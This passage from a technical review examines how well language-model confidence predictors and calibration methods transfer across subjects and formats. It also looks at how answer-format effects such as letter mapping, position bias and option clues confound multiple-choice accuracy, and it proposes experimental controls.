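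Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions alone, then on a mixture of trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Their transfer results include a case where the model's confidence ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated. A constant confidence of 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on all four |
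|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor trained on all four tasks. On story completion, both its ranking and its Brier score were poor because it gave low confidence to nearly everything. On new tasks it was mostly underconfident, whereas fine-tuned models are usually overconfident in their answer letters.

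Neither training set included the maths word problems, so the last row suggests that varied training data improves ranking on an unseen task. It didn't fix calibration on that task, where the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### Twenty thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, ran the main early study with open models. They trained confidence predictors on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, including ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and tested them on MMLU. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with a chat or instruction-tuned version of each.

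The study compared three methods: a probe, a probe with LoRA adapters added to the underlying model, and adapters with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe alone beat the untrained methods. On a version of MMLU without answer options, good performance required both the adapters and the prompt.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to outperform the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The gains became smaller after about 5,000. With the same graded answers, adding a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions greatly improved calibration, lowering ECE from 29.9 to 10.8 points. It barely changed how well the model's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.72.

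#### New subjects and new formats

The training questions included almost no social science, but the predictor with adapters and a prompt performed about as well on MMLU's social sciences as on its other three subject groups. This is encouraging, but social science is one of MMLU's easier groups, and the study has no predictor trained on social science for comparison. The training set also drew on 16 benchmarks, so its questions were much more varied than in a typical subject-split experiment.

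Grading adds some uncertainty to comparisons between subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open answers, and in a check on five MMLU subjects, accuracy based on its grades differed from accuracy based on human grades by 2 points in philosophy and 15 in anatomy. A predictor could therefore look miscalibrated on anatomy because of the grader.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained predictors on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open answers, and vice versa. Moving from multiple choice to open answers was harder. The plain probe didn't transfer well in that direction, but the predictor with adapters and a prompt transferred well and beat a probe trained on open answers.

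The hardest test used 62 easy programming problems, a type of task not in the training data. The untrained method is to ask the same model whether its answer is true or false.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0 | 46.4 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2 | 21.4 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
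| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7 | 56.1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Training improved how well all three models' confidence ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, but it improved calibration for only one model. The ECEs already include temperature scaling fitted on the original 16 benchmarks, so that correction didn't transfer to programming. Llama 2's AUROC of 0.80 is unreliable because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%).

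#### Detectors that don't transfer

Probes trained on fewer datasets often do worse. Many papers call these probes hallucination detectors because they are meant to flag false statements. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it tested did no better than chance on data outside the training distribution. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors for Qwen3 models on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither the new method nor an ordinary probe transferred reliably, probably because the datasets differed in answer format and in the kinds of errors the models made.

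*ICR Probe* (2025) reports a better result, with an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every unseen dataset. That is clearly above chance, but about one in three pairs of a right and a wrong answer could still be ranked in the wrong order.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models that reason before answering. The model states one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The training set contained 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The model made several attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning favoured the attempts with the highest reward:

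$$R = c + f + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr]$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 if the response has the required format, and s is the share of all attempts at the problem that were correct. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so the target is s. After reasoning, it can assess the answer it gave, so the target is c.

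The table gives results for the confidence stated after answering. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, while SimpleQA and TriviaQA have factual questions with short answers.

| Test questions | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (in-domain) | 78.0% | 2.8 | 0.81 | 81.7% | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 9.3 | 0.59 | 58.0% | 2.5 | 0.73 |
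| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 8.2 | 0.81 | 57.0% | 11.1 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 29.6 | 0.67 | 4.9% | 39.9 | 0.67 |

The 30B model's calibration transferred almost perfectly to GPQA. Without a reward for calibration, the same model had an ECE of 40.0 and an AUROC of 0.50 on that benchmark. On TriviaQA, the model trained with the reward was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than it was on maths, but its ECE was five times as high.

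The 7B model's result on GPQA is weaker than its ECE suggests. Its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 38.2%, its accuracy.

Both models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA. The 30B model's average confidence fell from about 82% on maths to at most 45%, but its accuracy fell to 5%. Similarly, the confidence of the Llama 2 model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on science fell too little when they tested it on law.

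#### A model that always says 80%

Finlay and colleagues also tested CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. On maths, the 30B version had an ECE of 2.3, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.51. They suspected that the model gave nearly the same confidence to every answer.

The results on the other benchmarks support this. The last column below is the average confidence implied by the accuracy and ECE, assuming the model is slightly underconfident on maths and overconfident elsewhere.

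| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.8% | 2.3 | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 19.0 | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 18.3 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 75.6 | 80.5% |

Always reporting 80.5% confidence would also reproduce all four of the model's published Brier scores to three decimal places. The model had learned roughly how often it solves the training problems and applied that number everywhere. This problem was visible in its AUROC but not in its low in-domain ECE.

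Swapping CALIBER's two targets changed calibration much more than ranking. For the 30B model, the swap raised ECE from 2.5 to 14.3 on GPQA and from 11.1 to 25.6 on TriviaQA, while AUROC fell by less than 0.02 on both.

### Reusing a correction from another benchmark

Some methods train much less than a whole predictor. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start with an existing confidence q and adjust it with two fitted numbers, w and b:

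$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'} = w\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} + b$$

This is Platt scaling, which is the same as temperature scaling for a yes/no prediction when the intercept b is 0. A language model then rewrites the answer with a phrase such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and three other language models judge how confident the new wording sounds.

Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on each of three benchmarks and tested it on all three, using five language models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the signal that transferred best, and the table shows how much the calibration error fell when q was based on it.

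| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every benchmark. Figures in the same column are easiest to compare because they start from the same uncorrected answers. On MMLU, the correction learned from TruthfulQA worked better than the one learned from MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a benchmark with only a slight bias yields a weak correction, so a correction learned from a benchmark with a strong bias in the same direction can be stronger.

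The explanation also implies that lowering confidence will worsen calibration on subjects where the model is already underconfident, as Kadavath and colleagues' trivia predictor was on new tasks. The matrix contains little evidence about ranking, because Platt scaling with a positive w leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

#### Agreement instead of labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate a model's confidence without grading its answers. They ask the model each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. One pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question, but the share of pairs that agree across many questions with similar confidence shows how consistent the model is. Their method, BASC, fits a step function that maps the original confidence to this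 expected agreement, so a new question needs only one answer.

One version uses the response's token probabilities as the original confidence. The other first trains a probe on the hidden state to predict agreement. The table shows average ECE when the calibration questions came from the test benchmark and when they came from a different benchmark of the same broad type.

| Method | Maths, same benchmark | Maths, other benchmark | Factual questions, same benchmark | Factual questions, other benchmark |
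|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| BASC with a trained probe | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |

The probe and the corrected token probabilities performed similarly when fitted and tested on the same benchmark, but the probe did better when tested on a different one. Applying the correction from one maths benchmark to another made the token probabilities worse overall. Even when fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the correction improved only calibration. The corrected probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.65 across all models and benchmarks, about the same as the uncorrected ones.

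BASC doesn't need correct answers, so a user with unlabelled questions from the new subject could refit it on them. This would remove the shift, but the method's main weakness would remain. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers agree perfectly, and BASC will learn to report high confidence.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A confidence predictor may have learned about the model's own knowledge, or it may have learned which questions are hard for any model. Either would help catch mistakes, but they should transfer differently to other subjects. A rule such as "chemistry questions often go wrong" doesn't help with law questions, while a signal that the model has failed to recall a fact might work in both subjects.

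Kapoor and colleagues tested whether a predictor could succeed just by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels, so the predictor could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as a plain probe, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Cues in the question therefore explain part of the success of the predictor trained on real answers, and the rest comes from assessing the answer.

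One model can assess another's answers, so the task doesn't require self-knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted which of Llama 2 7B's answers were correct better than Llama 2 did. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found the same with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's MMLU answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

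The researchers then removed the answers to make this knowledge matter less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers take these similar scores as evidence that models have little private information about their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. The two accuracies therefore can't show that either model had learned much, and a comparison of rankings would be more informative.

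#### Questions on which models disagree

Two models usually fail on many of the same questions, which makes knowledge specific to one of them hard to detect. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had seen different pretraining data, and compared them on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average confidence was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. Each predictor had learned something specific to its model, but not much.

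Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using probes on hidden states computed from the question alone. Across all questions, a probe on another model's hidden state usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as a probe on the model's own. The models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Where it differed, the probe on the model's own hidden state had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths problems.

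This test probably exaggerates the advantage, because anything the other model's probe has learned about that model's own success pushes its predictions in the wrong direction on exactly these questions. But this would not happen if hidden states contained no model-specific information. The advantage also grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with generated logic puzzles. Across different puzzles, simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the model's hidden states did. But the hidden states also helped somewhat to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same puzzle, which the puzzle's difficulty can't explain.

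None of these tests of model-specific knowledge involved a change of subject. Kadavath and colleagues trained and tested on trivia, and Ashuach and colleagues evaluated their probes within each benchmark. The clearest evidence about what transfers comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the graded answers of eight models. On a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that benchmark, but it matched that predictor's ECE only after recalibration with 5% of the new benchmark, roughly 700 graded answers. This transfer can't depend on self-knowledge, since most of the answers came from other models.

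## Telling knowledge apart from answer format

A model can have learned the answer to a question and still give the wrong letter, perhaps because it mixes up which letter belongs to which option. This is a format effect, a change in score caused by how the question is asked or answered rather than by the model's knowledge. We can't tell a format effect from missing knowledge by accuracy alone, and fine-tuning can change both.

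### One score, two unknowns

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions. It also handles a share F of them correctly as four-option questions, which means that it gives the right letter whenever it knows the answer. On all other questions it guesses evenly among the four letters. If K and F are independent, its accuracy is

$$F\left(K+\frac{1-K}{4}\right)+\frac{1-F}{4}$$

A model with K = 0.5 and F = 0.8 scores 55%. So does a model with K = 0.4 and F = 1, which knows less but never mishandles a question. The formula simplifies to

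$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4}FK$$

so the score depends only on the product of K and F, which is 0.4 for both models. A larger test would measure the product more precisely, but it couldn't separate the two factors.

The formula simplifies real models, which half-know many answers and rarely guess evenly. A long legal question is also probably harder to handle than a short one about colours. The formula is still useful because it shows that we need a second measurement in which K or F is known or stays the same.

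### Matching answers to letters

In the main early study of this skill, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 chose A, which was pizza. When they reversed the order, it still chose A, which was now French beans.

To measure this, they took 100 questions from OpenBookQA and asked each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders. A model's score was the share of orders in which it picked its most frequent answer. A model that picks the same answer in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. A model that always says A scores 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. Random guessing would score about 35%, since one option usually comes up more often by luck. GPT-2 and two other weak models scored close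 to 25%, so they were probably sticking to one letter or position rather than guessing at random.

Robinson and colleagues also compared letter answers with cloze prompting on the same questions. In cloze prompting, a program scores the text of each option separately, and the model sees neither the letters nor the other options. The table shows results for both methods, using the best of three cloze scoring rules for each model and benchmark. StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a story, and RACE-m tests reading comprehension.

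| Benchmark | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letters | Codex, cloze | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% | 41.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| StoryCloze | 76.4% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 97.4% |
| RACE-m | 57.2% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

GPT-3 scored 16 points lower on OpenBookQA when it had to answer with a letter than it did with cloze prompts. Codex, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on Python code, scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 with letters, doubling its score, but only 8 points higher with cloze prompts. Python code contains little elementary science, so most of the rise with letters probably came from skill at the format. Robinson and colleagues think code helps because programs constantly refer to list items by name or position. But code alone isn't enough, since fine-tuning GPT-2 on it hardly improved the model's consistency.

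Cloze scores aren't a pure measure of knowledge either. They also depend on how common an option's wording is, and the model can't compare the options.

#### A task that needs no knowledge

Questions that any model can answer give a cleaner measure of format skill. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, wrote prompts that state that corn is yellow, then ask what colour corn is and offer four colours. They asked each question in 12 versions, with the correct answer in each of the four positions and three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). Every model they tested got all the questions right when it could write the colour instead of a label, so any mistakes with the labels came from the format.

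Many of the models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour questions but much less accurate on MMLU, so their MMLU errors came mostly from the difficulty of the questions. Unusual labels were harder for some models. When the labels were Q/Z/R/X, these models gave high scores to A, B, C and D in earlier layers and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later ones.

In the formula above, the colour task sets K to 1, so a model's accuracy *a* on it gives

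$$F=\frac{4a-1}{3}$$

A colour score of 85% gives F = 0.8. If the same model scored 55% on law, K would be 0.5. If its colour score were 100%, the same law score would give K = 0.4. These estimates assume that the model handles law questions as well as colour questions, which is doubtful because law questions are much longer. The estimate of F is therefore probably too high, and the estimate of K too low.

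#### Choosing first, labelling later

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the same two steps inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict the correct option in ARC-Easy questions. Then they reassigned the letters without moving the options, so the letters might run C, A, D, B from top to bottom.

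Right after the last option, the probes could still detect the correct option's position in the list, but not the letter it now had. Near the point where the model answers, they could detect the letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and find its letter later. An adapter could damage or improve the second step without affecting the first.

### Preferred letters and positions

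Models often favour an answer letter or position regardless of the question. *SCOPE* credits Zheng and colleagues with the first large-scale measurement of this preference. Researchers usually test for it by moving the correct answer through every position and comparing the scores. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this test formally.

A model that can answer half the questions and picks A for the rest gets every question right when the correct answer is A, and half of the others. If the four letters are correct equally often, it scores 62.5%, the same as if it had guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer. But if A is correct 40% of the time it scores 70%, and if A is correct 10% of the time it scores 55%. The model can therefore score differently on two subjects just because their answer keys differ.

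*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) ran this test on questions about teaching and found that some models avoided D. The original answer key was roughly balanced, and the models' original scores were very close to their averages over the four positions, as expected from the example. D was always the last option, so the test can't show whether those models avoided the letter or the position. Telling these apart requires reassigning the letters, as Wong and colleagues did.

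Fine-tuning can also add a preference for particular answer letters. In a training set of 400 four-option questions, the share with B as the correct answer has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so B could easily be correct 28% of the time by chance. A model trained many times on such a small set may learn to favour B slightly.

### Clues in the options

A model may also do better than chance without knowing the answer if the options contain clues to it. For example, the correct option may tend to be longer or more carefully worded than the others. Wong and colleagues list option length among the features that earlier studies found to affect models' choices.

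Let g be the share of unknown answers that a model gets right from such clues. If it handles every question correctly, its accuracy is K + (1 − K)g. With K = 0.4 and g = 0.4, it scores 64%. On a test without clues, it would need K = 0.52 to do as well.

Clues are a particular problem for splits within one benchmark. If physics and sociology questions share exam-writing patterns, a model could learn those patterns from sociology and use them to answer physics questions, which would look like knowledge carrying over between subjects. The simplest check is to remove the questions and show the model only the options, before and after fine-tuning. If the options-only score rises, the model has learned something that doesn't depend on the question. A high score before fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because a capable model may be able to infer the missing question from the options.

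*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) shows, on a related task, that the same training can teach different models different things. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's OPT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that label one sentence as following from the other whenever the two share many words. With more training examples, up to 128, the smallest models improved on new questions of the original kind but still did poorly on HANS, while larger models improved on both. The smallest models may have learned only to rely on shared words.

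### Prompt wording and practice

The wording of the prompt matters too. Mosbach and colleagues tested most of their settings with three prompt templates and ten different samples of training examples. Results varied a lot, both for fine-tuned models and models that only saw examples in the prompt. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a base model can do. Using only one also favours the fine-tuned model, which was trained on that exact prompt for thousands of steps.

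Models may have trained on the format long before fine-tuning, because internet text contains many multiple-choice tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the colour task on saved versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, to narrow down when during training it learned to answer with letters. A low MMLU score from before that point is a poor measure of what the model knew.

Comparing old and new base models is complicated because a 2023 model may gain more from 400 practice questions than a 2026 model, even if both learn equally little about the subject. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice questions before comparing their scores.

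Practice may also explain some of the gains on benchmarks with a lot of room for improvement, such as Qwen3-8B's 25-point rise after training on 640 Winogrande sentences. In an example from Samplawski and colleagues, Ian volunteered to eat Dennis's menudo because "_ despised eating intestine", and the model has to choose whether Ian or Dennis fills the blank. Training on 640 such sentences probably taught an 8-billion-parameter model to use what it already knew when it has to answer immediately, rather than much new common sense. It may also have picked up clues in how people wrote the sentences.

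### What the answer-token check rules out

Balabanov and Linander found that even before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B gave almost no probability to tokens other than the letters a to e, with very few exceptions. They concluded that the model reliably understands the format of multiple-choice questions.

The check shows that fine-tuning can't have helped Mistral-7B much by teaching it to begin with a letter instead of a word such as "The". In studies that compare only the answer letters, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, tokens other than those letters can't directly lower accuracy.

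But the check can't rule out a wrong mapping from options to letters. A model that always answers "a" would pass, and GPT-3 chose A for both orders of the pizza question. On MMLU, even a model that answered "e" would pass, although the questions have only four options. Counting how often the model picks each letter would reveal these cases, and the colour task would reveal less obvious mapping errors.

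### Gains and losses on a new subject

Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions can raise accuracy on a subject that none of them cover. A rough calculation shows why this gain can hardly come from new knowledge of that subject. Suppose that training on Wang and colleagues' 397 social science questions raised accuracy on their 3,018 STEM test questions by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), or about 151 more right answers. The model would have guessed a quarter of any newly learned answers correctly anyway, so it would have to learn about 201 answers to gain 151. That is about one new STEM answer for every two social science questions.

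Better handling of the answer format could produce the same gain without the model learning any new facts. If the model knows half the STEM answers, a rise in F from 0.80 to 0.93 would be enough.

Most of the gain on the training subject may come from learning the answer format as well, since 400 questions cover little of any subject. If so, training on social sciences should help with STEM questions about as much as training on STEM does. Comparing the two models on the same test questions would then show almost no effect of training subject, even if both greatly improved on the base model.

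A drop in accuracy on a new subject is harder to interpret. The model may have forgotten facts, or it may still favour the right option internally but give the wrong letter. LoRA training can't erase anything from the base model, because the base weights stay frozen and removing the adapter restores every original answer. Any forgetting must therefore come from the adapter interfering with how the model uses what it knows.

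Wang and colleagues' models got worse at MMLU after training on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. To find out why, researchers could ask the same MMLU questions without answer letters. If accuracy recovers, the problem was in the letters. They could also train a probe like Wong and colleagues' on the fine-tuned model. If the probe can still identify the right option just after the end of the list, the failure probably comes later, when the model looks up the letter. If accuracy stays low without letters and the probe can't identify the right option, it becomes more likely that the training interfered with the knowledge itself.

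### Controls

#### A few examples in the prompt

The easiest control is to show the base model a few solved questions, which demonstrate the format without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned ensembles were still more accurate than their base model with three examples, but that doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught knowledge. Robinson and colleagues found that examples made models more consistent when the answer options were reordered, and three may be too few for a model to handle the format as well as it can.

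Mosbach and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning more fairly by using the same 16 examples for both. On HANS, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher on average for OPT models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and about the same as prompting for the 30-billion-parameter model. Sixteen examples can't contain much knowledge, so even a sizeable advantage for fine-tuning can come from better use of what a model already knows.

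#### Shuffled options

Another control is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter, and then average the probability of each option's text. Suppose a model always gives 97% to A and 1% to each of the other letters. Averaging gives every option 25%, which removes the false confidence.

If fine-tuning raises the ordinary score but not the averaged one, it has mostly changed the model's letter preferences to suit the answer key. Averaging can't recover knowledge that the model fails to connect to any letter; it only makes that failure visible as uncertainty.

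#### Format practice without a subject

Researchers could also train an adapter on several hundred colour questions and test it on STEM. The training answers are correct but contain nothing about science. If this adapter improves STEM scores as much as one trained on social sciences, the social science content made no difference. Real questions with random answer letters would be a worse control, because they would teach the model to ignore the options. Colour questions are short, so researchers should add irrelevant text to match the length of real exam questions.

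#### The same questions in two formats

Asking the same questions with and without answer options changes the format but keeps the topic fixed. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* with about 420 general knowledge questions, such as which band Paul McCartney belonged to. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the version of each that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the questions without options, two people compared each answer with a reference answer and a third settled disagreements.

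Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on accuracy on the multiple-choice tests, but it significantly lowered accuracy on the open questions. A study using only one format would have missed this difference.

Open answers remove letter preferences and clues in the options, and make lucky guesses rare. But they also require more knowledge. A model may recognise "The Beatles" in a list of four bands without being able to recall the name, so K is likely to be lower for open questions. The difference between the two scores therefore does not directly measure F.

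#### Crossing subject with format

A crossed design varies the subject and the answer format of the training questions separately. Suppose researchers fine-tune four copies of a model on 400 questions each, one copy for each combination of subject (law or science) and answer format (letter or written answer). All four copies then take the same four-option law test.

In this invented example, the base model has K = 0.5 on law and F = 0.6, so it scores 47.5%. Training with letters raises F to 0.9, training on law raises K to 0.54, and nothing else changes.

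| Training subject | Trained with letters | Trained with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| Science | 58.8% | 47.5% |

Science training without letters has no effect on law, while science training with letters raises the law score 11 points above the base model's. An ordinary subject-split experiment would include only the column for letters, so the gain could look like knowledge carrying over from science.

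Subtracting 25 points for guessing from every score and comparing the ratios recovers the changes in K and F. For both subjects, the adjusted scores after training with letters are 1.5 times those after training with written answers, so F is 50% higher. In both formats, the adjusted scores after law training are 1.08 times those after science training, so K is 8% higher. Differences in points are less consistent than ratios, with law training adding 2.7 points over science training with letters but 1.8 with written answers, because a model that handles the format better turns more of its knowledge into correct answers.

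If the ratios differ by more than chance would explain, K and F aren't independent. For example, training on law questions with letters might teach the model to handle long legal questions in particular.

The test also has to be large enough. MMLU's test set has 1,763 law questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The format effect would be obvious, but the effect of law training would be hard to detect without doing several training runs and comparing the models question by question.

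### The same logic in two notations

Samplawski and colleagues' circuit task comes closest to changing the format while keeping the problem the same. A program generates a random logic circuit and gives a true or false value for each input, and the model has to say whether the output is true or false. The prompt shows the circuit either as a diagram made of text characters or as an equivalent formula. The researchers trained models on 10,000 questions in one notation and tested them on 1,000 questions in each. These are the accuracies for point-estimate fine-tuning:

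| Model | Diagrams to diagrams | Diagrams to formulas | Formulas to formulas | Formulas to diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.1% | 83.1% | 84.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 82.3% | 84.0% | 64.5% |

Models transferred well only from diagrams to formulas, and Qwen3-4B did poorly even in that direction.

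After training on formulas, Qwen3-4B scored exactly 61.3% on diagrams with several methods, and the score didn't vary between random seeds. This almost certainly means that the model gave the same answer to every question, which was correct for 61.3% of them. Scores of 60% to 65% in the last column therefore show little or no transfer, even though random guessing would give 50%.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 38.7% on diagrams. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 61.3%, and the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the model was apparently giving the less common answer every time. Training on diagrams raised its score by 45.5 points, but switching to the other answer would have raised it by 22.6. About half of the gain could therefore come from a change of default answer, without any logic.

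The difference between the two directions probably depends on what the base model can already read. Formulas are common in code and textbooks, but circuit diagrams drawn in text characters are rare. A model that trains on diagrams has to learn both to read them and to evaluate the logic, and it can then apply the logic to formulas it already understands. Training on formulas gives it no practice with diagrams. Testing this would require the base models' scores on formulas, which the paper's comparison of the two notations doesn't include.

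#### From circuits to school subjects

The circuit task shows that a model can fail on a new notation even when the problem is the same. A drop in performance on a new subject therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge. Transfer between subjects may also be asymmetric. A model trained on formula-heavy STEM questions might handle plainly worded sociology questions better than a model trained on sociology questions would handle STEM ones.

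But the comparison is limited because a logic circuit follows the same few rules in either notation, so a model needs no new knowledge to switch between them. Moving from physics to law changes the facts as well as the wording, and a physics question has no equivalent in law. The circuit models also had 10,000 training questions, about 25 times as many as a typical MMLU training set.

The check for a default answer applies unchanged to new subjects. Before crediting a model with ability in one, researchers should compare its accuracy with the score it would get by always choosing the most common correct letter in that test.

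### Calibration also depends on the format

Two models with the same accuracy can have different calibration if one of them mishandles the format. Suppose both models from the start of this section are 100% confident when they know an answer and 25% confident when they don't, whether or not they give the right letter. For the model with K = 0.4 and F = 1, average confidence is 55%, which matches its accuracy. For the model with K = 0.5 and F = 0.8, average confidence is 62.5%, which is 7.5 points above its accuracy. When this model is fully confident, it is right 85% of the time, because it sometimes attaches the wrong letter to an answer it knows.

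In the circuit task, accuracy carried over to another notation better than calibration did. When Qwen3-8B moved from diagrams to formulas, its accuracy fell by only 2 points, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.7 to 11.9. When Qwen3-4B moved from formulas to diagrams, its ECE rose from 2.5 to 26.6. It gave the same answer to every diagram, with an average confidence of about 88% if it was overconfident in every bin. Temperature scaling fitted on formulas raised the ECE further, to 29.3.

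Practice with the answer format can raise a model's confidence even if the model has learned nothing more about the subject. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the differences between the scores of the answer letters kept growing during training, and larger differences mean higher confidence.

The effect of further training can depend on the format of the test. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, instruction tuning worsened many measures of calibration on multiple-choice questions but improved some on open-ended versions of the same questions. The probability of the most likely answer letter, the usual measure of confidence in subject-split experiments, was well calibrated for most models but very badly calibrated for the instruction-tuned versions of all the Llama 2 and Mistral models.

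Some of the difference between formats could come from the confidence measures. Confidence in a multiple-choice letter comes from one token, whereas many of Moore and colleagues' measures for open answers average over all the tokens the model writes. Asking models to rate a finished answer in both formats would allow a closer comparison, although predictors trained on multiple-choice answers don't always transfer to open ones.
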